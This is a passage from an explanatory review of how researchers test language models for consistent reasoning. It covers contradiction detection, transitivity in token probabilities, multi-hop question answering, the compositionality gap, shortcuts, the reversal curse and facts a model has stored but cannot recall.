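The problems would still be good material for such a test. A tester could give the model only the premises for the PIN, ask whether Emma can enter, then repeat this in separate prompts for the fingerprint and the escort. The model should answer yes each time. The tester can also delete one premise from each prompt. Because the proofs are minimal, the conclusion then doesn't follow, so a model that always answers yes would fail. Wu and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

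### Judging whether statements fit together

A model might contradict itself less if it could detect conflicting statements. Lin and colleagues tested whether models detect such conflicts, using 380 prompts that gave contradictory relations between fictional places and allowed the answer "inconsistent". OpenAI's o4-mini detected the contradiction 99% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and GPT-4o 15%.

*LogiConBench* (2026) covers this ability more broadly, with 14 models and sets of two to five statements. Consider three statements about a museum with a café:

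- The museum is open.
- The museum and the café are both open.
- The museum or the café is open, or both are.

These three statements can be labelled true or false in eight ways, but only four are possible. For instance, if the second statement is true, the other two must be true. The benchmark generates such sets from a graph of formulas and calculates which labellings are possible.

In one task, the model sees a single labelling and decides whether it leads to a contradiction. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time with two to four statements and 87.5% of the time with five. *LogiConBench* reports that the most advanced models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, score 85% to 95%, but its detailed results for Gemini without examples are only 57% to 63%. Average accuracy can hide a bias toward one answer. With five statements, Claude 3.5 Haiku called nearly every labelling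 consistent, accepting 95% of the consistent ones but recognizing only 2% of the contradictory ones.

Another task asks for all the possible labellings. GPT-5 gave a complete and correct list for 38% of the sets with two statements, 44% with three, 25% with four and 7% with five. Its best average, 34%, came from prompts containing three examples with worked reasoning. Most other models scored near zero.

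Much of this gap can be explained by errors compounding over many decisions, though the benchmark's developers see it as evidence of deeper weaknesses in systematic search. A complete list for five statements requires 32 correct decisions. If GPT-5 made each decision separately with the accuracy it showed on single labellings, it would get complete lists for about 66%, 43%, 19% and 1% of the sets with two, three, four and five statements. These figures are close to the observed ones for three or more statements, and only the result for two statements is clearly worse than expected.

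In both tasks, the model examines statements that someone else supplied. It could do this perfectly and still give incompatible answers in separate conversations, where the answers never appear together.

### Transitivity in a model's probabilities

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) introduces the PROBCT tests, which compare a model's responses to separate prompts. One item has three parts: a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal, and a golden retriever is a mammal. Anyone who accepts the first two should accept the last. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to "dog" or "mammal" as the next word, rather than collecting answers, and rescale it into a probability that the word is acceptable there.

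If the three probabilities are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the rule fails only when the model accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. Treating the three as independent, the probability that it holds is

$$1 - p_1 p_2 (1 - p_3).$$

When every probability is one half, this is 87.5%, so a model passes an item only if it scores above that. The 12 models tested were small and open, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and had not had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

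The larger models mostly did worse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of items passed fell from 81% for the smallest model to 40% for the largest, and the Llama and Qwen families showed a similar decline. The average probabilities for Gemma suggest why:

| Model | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | Rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 89% |
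| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 72% |

The last column applies the formula to the averages, only as an illustration. The larger model assigns a higher probability to the premises but a lower one to "mammal" as the continuation of "A golden retriever is a". The lower probability is hardly a mistake, since most people would say "dog". Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

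Low confidence in the premises also raises the small model's score, because a rule of the form "if both premises, then the conclusion" can't fail when a premise is false. A model that rejected every premise would satisfy the rule on every item. A fair test of transitivity would keep only the items whose premises the model accepts, and ask about the conclusion in a form where "dog" isn't an alternative answer to "mammal", such as a yes-or-no question.

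## What multi-hop accuracy leaves out

A multi-hop benchmark is a set of questions that each require several facts, with a reference answer for every question. The model usually answers each question once, and its accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference. For MuSiQue, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built about 25,000 questions by joining simpler ones. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" combines three:

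1. At what location did Billy Giles die? (Belfast)
2. What part of the UK is Belfast located in? (Northern Ireland)
3. What is the unit of currency in Northern Ireland? (pound sterling)

In the standard setup, the model also receives 20 paragraphs, some with the necessary facts and the rest as distractors.

A model can answer "pound sterling" without getting the intermediate steps right. Placing Giles's death in Liverpool will produce the same answer, and so will a guess that he was British. If the model answers "euro", the answer alone doesn't show which step went wrong. The benchmark also tests only one route to the conclusion, so it can't show whether the model would answer differently if the question described Belfast in another way.

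Trivedi and colleagues tried to stop models from skipping steps. They found a question in an older dataset, HotpotQA, about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the title without working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. To catch such cases, they deleted the earlier answer from each sub-question and had a trained model try to answer it anyway. If the model succeeded, they dropped that combination of sub-questions.

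Skipping steps raises accuracy most on long chains. A model that gets each hop right 90% of the time, independently, will correctly answer 81% of two-hop questions and 66% of four-hop questions. A shortcut that finds the answer from the last hop alone 70% of the time is therefore less accurate than step-by-step reasoning on two-hop questions but more accurate on four-hop questions. The filter removes many such shortcuts, but it relied on models from 2021 that were given paragraphs to read. A current model in a closed-book test may remember associations that those models never learned.

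### Why accuracy doesn't settle consistency

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 items by one route and on 80 by another. If it fails on the same 20 items both times, both routes are right on 80. If it fails on a different 20 each time, both are right on only 60, and the routes disagree on the other 40. For accuracies $a$ and $b$, the share of items right on both routes lies between

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(a, b),$$

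and the disagreement rate lies between $|a-b|$ and $\min(1,\; 2-a-b)$. The lower limit assumes that the model gives the same wrong answer whenever both routes fail.

| Accuracy on the two routes | Both right | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 90–95% | 0–10% |
| 80% and 80% | 60–80% | 0–40% |
| 90% and 70% | 60–70% | 20–40% |
| 54% and 46% | 0–46% | 8–100% |

The last row roughly matches GPT-5.1's accuracy on MuSiQue, first with the Direct version and then with the Incremental one. Almost any amount of disagreement was possible at those accuracies, so Madhwal and colleagues had to compare the answers to find that 59.7% of them agreed. Accuracy limits the possible disagreement much more when it is close to 100%.

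### The compositionality gap

A tester can learn more by also asking about each hop separately. Press and colleagues did this in 2022 with GPT-3 models and two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often answered both sub-questions correctly but got the full question wrong. The *compositionality gap* is the share of full questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers every sub-question correctly. Larger models answered more single-hop questions correctly, but their multi-hop accuracy improved more slowly, so the gap didn't shrink.

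The gap is closely related to the comparison of direct and stepwise questions. A model that gets every hop right will normally reach the right answer in steps, so a wrong direct answer will disagree with the stepwise one. But the gap leaves out every item with a wrong hop, even when the direct and stepwise answers disagree.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap for newer models. Their broadest comparison used 100 items from each of four tasks: naming the capital of the country that contains a given park, giving the birth year of a given book's author, arithmetic, and translating antonyms. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for the model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, but it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. Size therefore seems to help, contrary to the GPT-3 result, but with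 diminishing returns. Press and colleagues prompted their models with full questions, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick gave ten short examples of inputs and outputs, from which the model had to infer the task.

Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap more for OpenAI's models than for DeepSeek's. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning models could use at most 2,000 tokens to think.

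Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside a small Llama model for signs of the bridge entity. When the model correctly gave the Spanish word for an antonym, its middle layers usually contained a clear trace of the English antonym. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found almost no trace of the director. Their method can miss information that the model stores in another form, but the result suggests that a model can answer a two-hop question correctly without first identifying the bridge entity.

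### Removing shortcuts

A model can skip a hop by associating two names that often appear together in its training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to identify the year, 1984, and then the host, but it may answer "the United States" because many training texts mention Johansson and the United States together.

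The questions in the SOCRATES dataset combine well-known facts from Wikidata in ways that ordinary texts seldom do. The dataset excludes any question whose first and last entities appear in the same document, under any of their known names, in a search of about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. This search only approximates a check of the models' training data, because most developers don't publish theirs. The final set has 7,232 questions, whose bridge entities are cities, countries, universities or years.

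For each model, the researchers also removed questions it could guess, meaning those it still answered correctly when the prompt said only "the year the person was born". The prompts told the models to answer immediately, and the researchers excluded answers in which a model wrote out the bridge entity first. The score is the share of correct answers among questions for which the model knows both facts, so it is 100% minus the compositionality gap, measured under stricter conditions.

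| Model | All questions | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country, mostly because the document search removed so many of the other country questions. An equal mix would have produced a much higher score. The researchers suspect that models do well on country questions because training texts often present facts about a country together. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, its overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and it did about equally well with both types of bridge.

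Without the precautions, scores on a similar set of questions were about three times as high. Yang and colleagues also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used, and found that in 85% of them, the person and the answer appeared together at least once in one public collection of training text. For questions about the capital of a person's country, the figure was 100%. A right answer is therefore weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, although appearing together once doesn't prove that a model used the association.

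In a path-consistency test, one route may have a shortcut that the other lacks. A model might associate Uluru with Canberra but have no such help on the Olympic route. It would then answer the Uluru question correctly but might get the Olympic question wrong. That disagreement would reveal a weakness that accuracy on the Uluru question alone would not show. If both routes have shortcuts, the answers can agree without any reasoning, so the tester has to check each route for shortcuts.

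### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

All these scores treat an answer as either right or wrong. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* introduced a *consistency score* that compares the probabilities behind the answers. It uses the prompts about Stevie Wonder's mother described earlier, a one-hop prompt that names him and a two-hop prompt that calls him the singer of "Superstition". Let $p_2(w)$ and $p_1(w)$ be the probabilities that the model assigns to $w$ as the next token after the two-hop prompt and the one-hop prompt. The score is

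$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w p_1(w)\log p_2(w) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w p_2(w)\log p_1(w).$$

The consistency score is never above zero, and it equals zero only if the model is certain of the same token both times. It doesn't require a reference answer, so it works even if the model is wrong about Stevie Wonder's mother. It can also change when probabilities shift slightly, even if the final answer stays the same.

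As a measure of agreement, however, the score mixes consistency with confidence. Suppose the only possible answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney":

| Probability of "Canberra" on each prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 0 |
| 90% and 90% | −0.33 |
| 50% and 50% | −0.69 |
| 90% and 50% | −0.95 |
| 90% and 10% | −2.08 |

In the second and third rows, the model responds identically to both prompts, but the scores differ because it is less certain in the third. If it were equally likely to give each of the same three answers on both prompts, the score would be −1.10, worse than the score for the mismatched pair in the fourth row. Subtracting rerun disagreement, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

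The score also covers only the first token, so it doesn't distinguish between two people with the same first name. A tester needs the full list of probabilities, which commercial services generally don't provide.

The researchers used the score to track changes within one item, where some of these flaws matter less. For 45,595 pairs of prompts, they adjusted the model's internal state to strengthen its recall of the bridge entity, then checked whether the two-hop response moved closer to the one-hop response. At the most favourable layer, it did in 61% to 65% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. They tested only three models, all from the 2023 LLaMA-2 family, so the result may not hold for current models.

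### Answers without written steps in newer models

Models have improved at answering multi-hop questions without written steps since SOCRATES. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* links facts through numbers in questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Always giving the most common answer for a question template would be correct less than 5% of the time.

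GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, got 31% and 7% right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance with four hops. If each two-hop question were paired with a three-hop question that had the same correct answer, Gemini, at these accuracies, would give different answers within at least 26% of the pairs.

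For the two newer models, the prompt also listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which improved their scores somewhat. The numbers add no information, but they may let the model do more computation before it answers. With them, Gemini's two-hop score rose from 46% to 60% and its three-hop score from 18% to 34%. Users can't switch off Gemini's private reasoning, so Greenblatt started its reply for it and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen and inflated the scores.

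In one version of the test, the prompt included a table of facts for each hop, so the model only had to look them up. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. This suggests that much of the difficulty of closed-book questions comes from recalling facts partway through a chain, although matching table entries may also be an easier kind of step.

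### Right answers with wrong chains

When a model does write out its steps, a tester can score those too. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) matched each written step to a fact in Freebase, a large database, and checked whether the facts formed a connected path from the question to the answer. For "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?", a valid chain goes from Justin to his father, Jeremy, then to Jeremy's other son, Jaxon. A model that writes "Jaxon Bieber was born in Canada" as its second step has stated a fact that doesn't connect Jaxon to Justin.

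Across six models and two datasets, the models scored about 16 points higher on final answers than on chains. On one dataset, ChatGPT scored 50 for its answers and 37 for its chains. Some of this difference comes from the checking program. In a sample of 100 ChatGPT chains, it accepted only 84% of those that human experts considered valid. By a rough calculation, correcting for this would reduce ChatGPT's gap from 13 points to about 8. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow, but this is clear on only one of the two datasets. The models are also old, and the largest are LLaMA 2 and ChatGPT.

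Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine newer models on all 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set and 498 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset. They asked for a *reasoning graph*, in which each step has a sub-question, an answer and supporting paragraphs, and arrows show which steps depend on which. In the first setting, the model received all the steps with their answers and only had to draw the arrows. In the second, it received the sub-questions and had to answer them as well. In the third, it had to produce the whole graph from the original question and the paragraphs. These are some of the MuSiQue results, out of 100:

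| Model | Arrows, with steps given | Answers to given sub-questions | Steps found unaided | Arrows found unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.4 | 69.7 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 46.8 | 93.4 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.2 | 67.4 | 86.1 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.5 | 41.9 | 86.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 38.6 | 68.8 | 34.4 |

The stronger models almost always combined given steps correctly, but were less reliable at splitting a question into those steps. Splitting got harder as chains grew longer. The share of steps found without help fell from 92% on two-hop questions to 81% on four-hop questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 78% to 34% for Llama-3.1-70B.

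The low scores for sub-answers are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues measured word overlap with the reference, so "He died in Belfast" would score only 40 against "Belfast". A wordy model could score low even when its answers are correct, which may explain part of GPT-5's surprisingly low score. The graph scores have a similar weakness because each question has only one reference graph. A model that goes straight from Belfast to the currency of the United Kingdom has a valid chain but loses credit for omitting Northern Ireland.

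Liu and colleagues treat the graph as the model's output and don't assume that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A good graph therefore doesn't guarantee that the model would follow the same steps on another route. *Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores how closely the structure of a model's written chain resembles that of a human example, and a high score doesn't guarantee this either.

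### Adding a second route

Each method catches errors that another misses:

| What the model does | Multi-hop accuracy | Path consistency | Scoring the written chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same wrong answer on both routes | detects it | misses it | detects it if the error is in a written step |
| Is right on the benchmark's route and wrong on another | misses it | detects it | usually misses it |
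| Reaches the right answer through a wrong step | misses it | detects it only if the other answer differs | detects it |

Accuracy and chain scores also require reference material, which a path-consistency test can do without.

A tester can easily get two kinds of route pair from existing multi-hop datasets. MuSiQue's sub-questions use placeholders such as "#1" for earlier answers, as *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes, so a program can insert the model's own answers and ask the question in steps. 2WikiMultiHopQA has "inference" questions that merge two relations into one. According to *ConRAG* (2026), the dataset uses 28 rules for this, one of which turns "father" followed by "father" into "paternal grandfather". The tester can ask for Prince William's paternal grandfather in one prompt and for the father of his father in another.

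A route through different facts takes more effort. MuSiQue's question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" leads through Sam Nujoma to Hifikepunye Pohamba. To add a second route, the tester can:

1. Find another fact that identifies the bridge entity. Nujoma won Namibia's presidential election in 1994.
2. Write a question that keeps the last hop: "Who succeeded the winner of Namibia's 1994 presidential election as president?"
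3. Check that the two questions are equivalent and look for shortcuts on the new route.
4. For a facts-given test, add a paragraph about the 1994 election to both prompts. For a closed-book test, remove all the paragraphs.
5. Ask about each hop separately, then score both final answers against the reference and against each other.

Some questions make poor pairs. The *Titanic* was built in Belfast, so "What currency is used where the *Titanic* was built?" would be a second route for the Billy Giles question. But a model could place Giles's death in Liverpool and the shipyard in Glasgow and still answer "pound sterling" both times. A last hop is better if each likely mistake leads to a different answer. Another MuSiQue question leads to Vienna and asks when Napoleon occupied it. The reference answer is 1805, but his army occupied the city again in 1809, so the last hop has two correct answers.

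## Finding out why two routes disagree

If the item is sound, a disagreement means that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show why. The model may have switched answers by chance, as it sometimes does when the prompt stays the same. It may never have learned one of the facts, or it may have learned the fact but fail to recall it from the direction in which the question approaches it. It may also recall every fact and still fail to combine them. A tester can usually tell these causes apart in six steps:

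| Step | Result that points to a cause | Result that rules one out |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the item | Both answers are defensible: faulty item | Only one is defensible: the item is sound |
| Repeat both prompts | The routes disagree no more often than reruns do: randomness | They disagree much more often: randomness isn't the main cause |
| Ask each fact alone | The model gets one wrong: the fact is missing, or the model can't recall it from this direction | It gets them all right: it probably fails to combine them |
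| Supply the facts in the prompt | The answers still differ: failure to combine | The answers agree: the model can combine facts that it has in front of it |
| Replace the description with the name | The answer becomes right: the model had trouble identifying the thing described | The answer stays wrong: the trouble is in a later hop |
| Ask the relation in reverse | The model gets it right: it has the fact but doesn't recall it from the original direction | It gets this wrong too: the fact is probably missing |

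Rechecking comes first because it needs no model, and because a faulty item makes all the later results meaningless.

Each new question should go to the model in a new conversation, since an earlier wrong answer can affect the next one. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, pressed small models with false corrections until they gave up an answer they had got right, then asked again. With the whole conversation still in the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly. When the earlier conversation contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, it answered 42 correctly. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same comparison showed no clear difference, but starting a new conversation takes almost no extra work.

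When supplying the facts, the tester should include some that the question doesn't need. If Canberra is the only capital in the prompt, the model can give the right answer without combining any facts.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a statement doesn't always produce a valid reversal. The reverse question, like the original, must have a single answer. The hop from Uluru to Australia can't be tested this way, because Australia contains many landmarks.

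### An invented example

Suppose a model answers "Athens" to the Olympic question and "Canberra" to the Uluru question. (The model and all its answers here are invented.) The tester goes through the steps:

1. The item is sound, since nobody could defend "Athens" as the capital of Australia.
2. The tester asks each question ten times. The Olympic question gets "Athens" eight times and "Canberra" twice, and the Uluru question always gets "Canberra". The routes disagree in 80 of the 100 possible comparisons. Reruns disagree in 16 of 45 comparisons for the Olympic question and in none for the Uluru question, or 18% on average. Chance plays some part, but most of the disagreement comes from the route.
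3. Asked about single facts, the model places Uluru in Australia and gives Canberra as Australia's capital. But it names Greece as the host of the 2000 Games.
4. The tester puts all three facts in the prompt, along with the host of the 2004 Games and the capital of Greece. The model now answers "Canberra" to both questions, so it can combine the facts.
5. Replacing "the country that hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics" with "Australia" gives "What is the capital of Australia?", which the model has already answered correctly.
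6. The tester asks, "In what year did Australia host the Summer Olympics for the second time?" The model answers "2000".

The model has evidently learned that Australia hosted the 2000 Games, but it can recall this only when the question starts from Australia, not when it starts from the Games. If it had also failed the reverse question, the most likely explanation would be that it never learned who the host was. If it had named Australia in step 3 but kept answering "Athens" to the full question, the problem would be in combining the facts. Even a model that does well when the prompt supplies the facts can have this problem, since recalling a fact partway through a chain seems to be harder than recalling it alone.

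Replacing the description with a name added nothing here because on a two-hop route it repeats one of the single-fact questions. It is more useful on longer routes, such as "Which lake lies at the centre of the capital of the country that hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics?" The tester can first replace the description of the country with "Australia", then the description of the capital with "Canberra". The first replacement that corrects the answer shows which hop went wrong.

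Diagnosing one disagreement reveals little about a model in general. To find the main cause across a whole test, the tester should run the steps on all the disagreements and on some pairs that agree. If the model gets single facts wrong almost as often for pairs that agree as for pairs that disagree, missing facts don't explain much of the disagreement.

### Indirect questions on MMLU

A question can also be hard because it approaches a familiar subject from an unfamiliar angle. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to measure this with MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They sampled about 100 questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was a paraphrase. The other was an indirect question, which described the key people or things by a property or event instead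 of naming them. Six models, none of them at today's frontier, answered all three versions at temperature 0. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect | Change from original to indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 | −6.2 |
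| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 | −14.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 | −14.6 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 | −7.0 |

Accuracy fell by 19.8 points in both law and moral scenarios, 13.5 in computer science, 8.3 in biology, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history.

Reddy M and Karmakar see this as a sign of memorization. MMLU is public, so models may have seen its questions in training and come to rely on the familiar wording. But an indirect question also adds a hop, because the model has to work out what the description refers to. If it knows the identifying fact 90% of the time and otherwise gets the question wrong, accuracy should fall by a tenth, from 61.5% to about 55%, which is almost exactly the observed result. If it instead guesses among the four options when it doesn't know the fact, the expected fall is only about 4 points. The extra hop therefore may not explain the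 whole fall, but we'd expect some fall even if no model had seen an MMLU question.

The paraphrases make both explanations less convincing, because they add no hop yet account for 5.1 of the 7.0 points lost. Accuracy fell only another 1.9 points, or 11 answers out of 576, from the paraphrased to the indirect version. Perhaps the models could identify nearly everything from its description, or perhaps many of the indirect versions didn't add a hop. In moral scenarios, for instance, a typical question describes two short episodes and asks which involve clear wrongdoing, so there is seldom a named thing to replace.

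The paraphrases would make the models do worse if the models had memorized the original wording, but also if the paraphrases were faulty. Reddy M and Karmakar don't describe any check that the paraphrases kept the same correct answers. GPT-4o isn't a safe choice for writing them, since it produced faulty rewordings of theorems in FormInv.

The published figures also conflict. Scores fall by 7.0 points from the original questions to the indirect ones when averaged over models, but by 11.5 when averaged over subjects, although both averages should cover the same answers. The discrepancy is in the original scores, which average 61.5% over models and 66.0% over subjects. Nearly all the figures are consistent with a test of 96 questions, 16 per subject, except the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. If the subject figures are right, these two models together scored about 69% on the original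 questions instead of 56%, and lost about 15 points on the indirect ones. GPT-4o's apparent robustness may therefore come from a mistake in the table.

DeepSeek-R1's 29% is suspicious too, since random guessing would give 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that the model has stored MMLU in a compressed, conceptual form. I think a fault in how they read its answers is more likely, because in another of their experiments the model never restored a word they had deleted from a question, while the other five models did so at least half the time.

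The results by subject also support the memorization reading less well than the paper claims. The paper links the large drops in law and moral scenarios to how often MMLU questions appear online, but the high rates it cites are for other subjects, such as accounting and philosophy, and each is based on nine questions. Law and moral scenarios aren't among the 15 subjects with the highest rates.

A better experiment would test each identification separately, keep only the questions whose identification the model gets right, and compare the indirect version with a human-checked paraphrase.

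### Facts that work in only one direction

A route determines the direction in which the model must use each fact. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" and "the star of *Top Gun*" both describe Tom Cruise, but a model that can name his mother may still be unable to identify him from her name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*.

They first gave GPT-3 extra training on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the training sentences put the description first, the largest model named the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never did, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

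They then asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. This gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded on only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as success. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid talking about private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed a similar gap. The gap disappears if the prompt states the fact.

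Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness on a larger scale in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. They examined about 100 million statements that an automated process had extracted from GPT-4.1 by asking it about one thing after another. Spouse and sibling relationships are symmetric, so if A's spouse is B, then B's spouse is A. Yet only 16% of the spouse statements and 23% of the sibling statements had the reverse statement in the collection.

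The extraction might have missed the rest, so Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing counterparts of 100 spouse statements. It returned the expected person 9% of the time, someone or something else 78% of the time, and nothing 13% of the time.

They conclude that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric, but they didn't ask it to judge that. A model can correctly answer that marriage works both ways and still fail to recall who is married to B. The 9% is the success rate on 100 statements that had all failed once already, so it doesn't measure how often the model succeeds in general. If those 100 are typical of the statements with a missing half, GPT-4.1 could give both halves for about a quarter of all its spouse statements (16%, plus 9% of the remaining 84%).

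Some of the failures may have other causes. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that only about 75% of the statements in the collection are true, and they don't mention checking these 100. If GPT-4.1 invented a husband for a real woman, we shouldn't expect it to name her when someone asks about him. People also remarry, so a different name isn't always a mistake.

Newer models have much less trouble with reverse questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the article mentions Oasis first, asking where the band first played is a *direct* question, and asking which band first played at the Boardwalk is a *reverse* question. GPT-5 could answer direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it had stored, by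 a measure explained below, and reverse questions on 74%. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

The gap disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. Another possibility is that, when "Oasis" is among the options, the model starts from Oasis and checks whether its first gig was at the Boardwalk, which is the direction it can already handle.

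*Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) offers some support for this. Its experiments concern parents and children, where a model may be able to name a child's parent but not the parent's child. Scoring candidate answers in the direction the model can answer produced more accurate answers to the reverse questions than scoring them in reverse. A tester can use the same method to check whether a model has learned a fact at all.

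*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that reversal failures also occur in diffusion language models, even though direction should matter less for them. These models can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right.

### Missing facts and facts out of reach

A model may have learned the right answer even if it gives the same wrong one every time. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each question asked for a spouse, manufacturer, record label or author, and each model answered it 1,000 times. For 56% of the questions, all the answers were wrong.

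The researchers also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. If the model hadn't produced the reference answer, they added it to the list of answers to be ranked. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. On a stricter count, the figure was 7.2%.

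One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

The classifier recognizes the answer here, using information that a user can't see. The models did less well when asked whether an answer was true, though better than you would expect from their answer probabilities. Asking a model to judge an answer can therefore reveal some, but not all, of the facts that it doesn't produce.

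Commercial models hide their internal activity, so Calderon and colleagues instead give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer, and ask it to continue or to answer a question at that point. If it is right more than half the time, they count the fact as *encoded*, meaning that the model has stored it. They count the fact as *known* only if the model also correctly answers each of four questions about it, two direct and two reverse, more than half the time without the article.

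The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first and 11% to 12% with reasoning. The standard is strict, since a model fails it by missing just one of the four questions. The opening of an article may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to avoid guessable facts. Even so, when a current model gets a well-documented fact wrong, such as the host of the Olympics, it is more likely to have failed to recall the fact than to lack it.

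Obscure facts were harder to recall even when the models had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. A route through an obscure fact may therefore fail where a route through a famous one succeeds, even if the model has encoded both.

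If a model fails questions about a single fact in both directions, the tester can ask again and let it reason before answering. For models built to reason, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. So a recovered fact was probably stored, although the model may have worked it out from other facts.

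Calderon and colleagues found that phrasing had no significant effect on overall performance, but this measure can hide changes on individual questions like those that Faghih and colleagues found.

### Well-connected facts

A model may also hold on to a fact better if it knows more about the things involved. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, measure this with *Neighbor-Consistency Belief*, or NCB. They start from a target question and add $m$ neighbouring questions about related facts. If $\hat p_0$ is the share of attempts on which the model answers the target question correctly, and $\hat p_i$ the share for neighbour $i$, then

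$$\mathrm{NCB} = \hat p_0 \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i^{\,1/m}.$$

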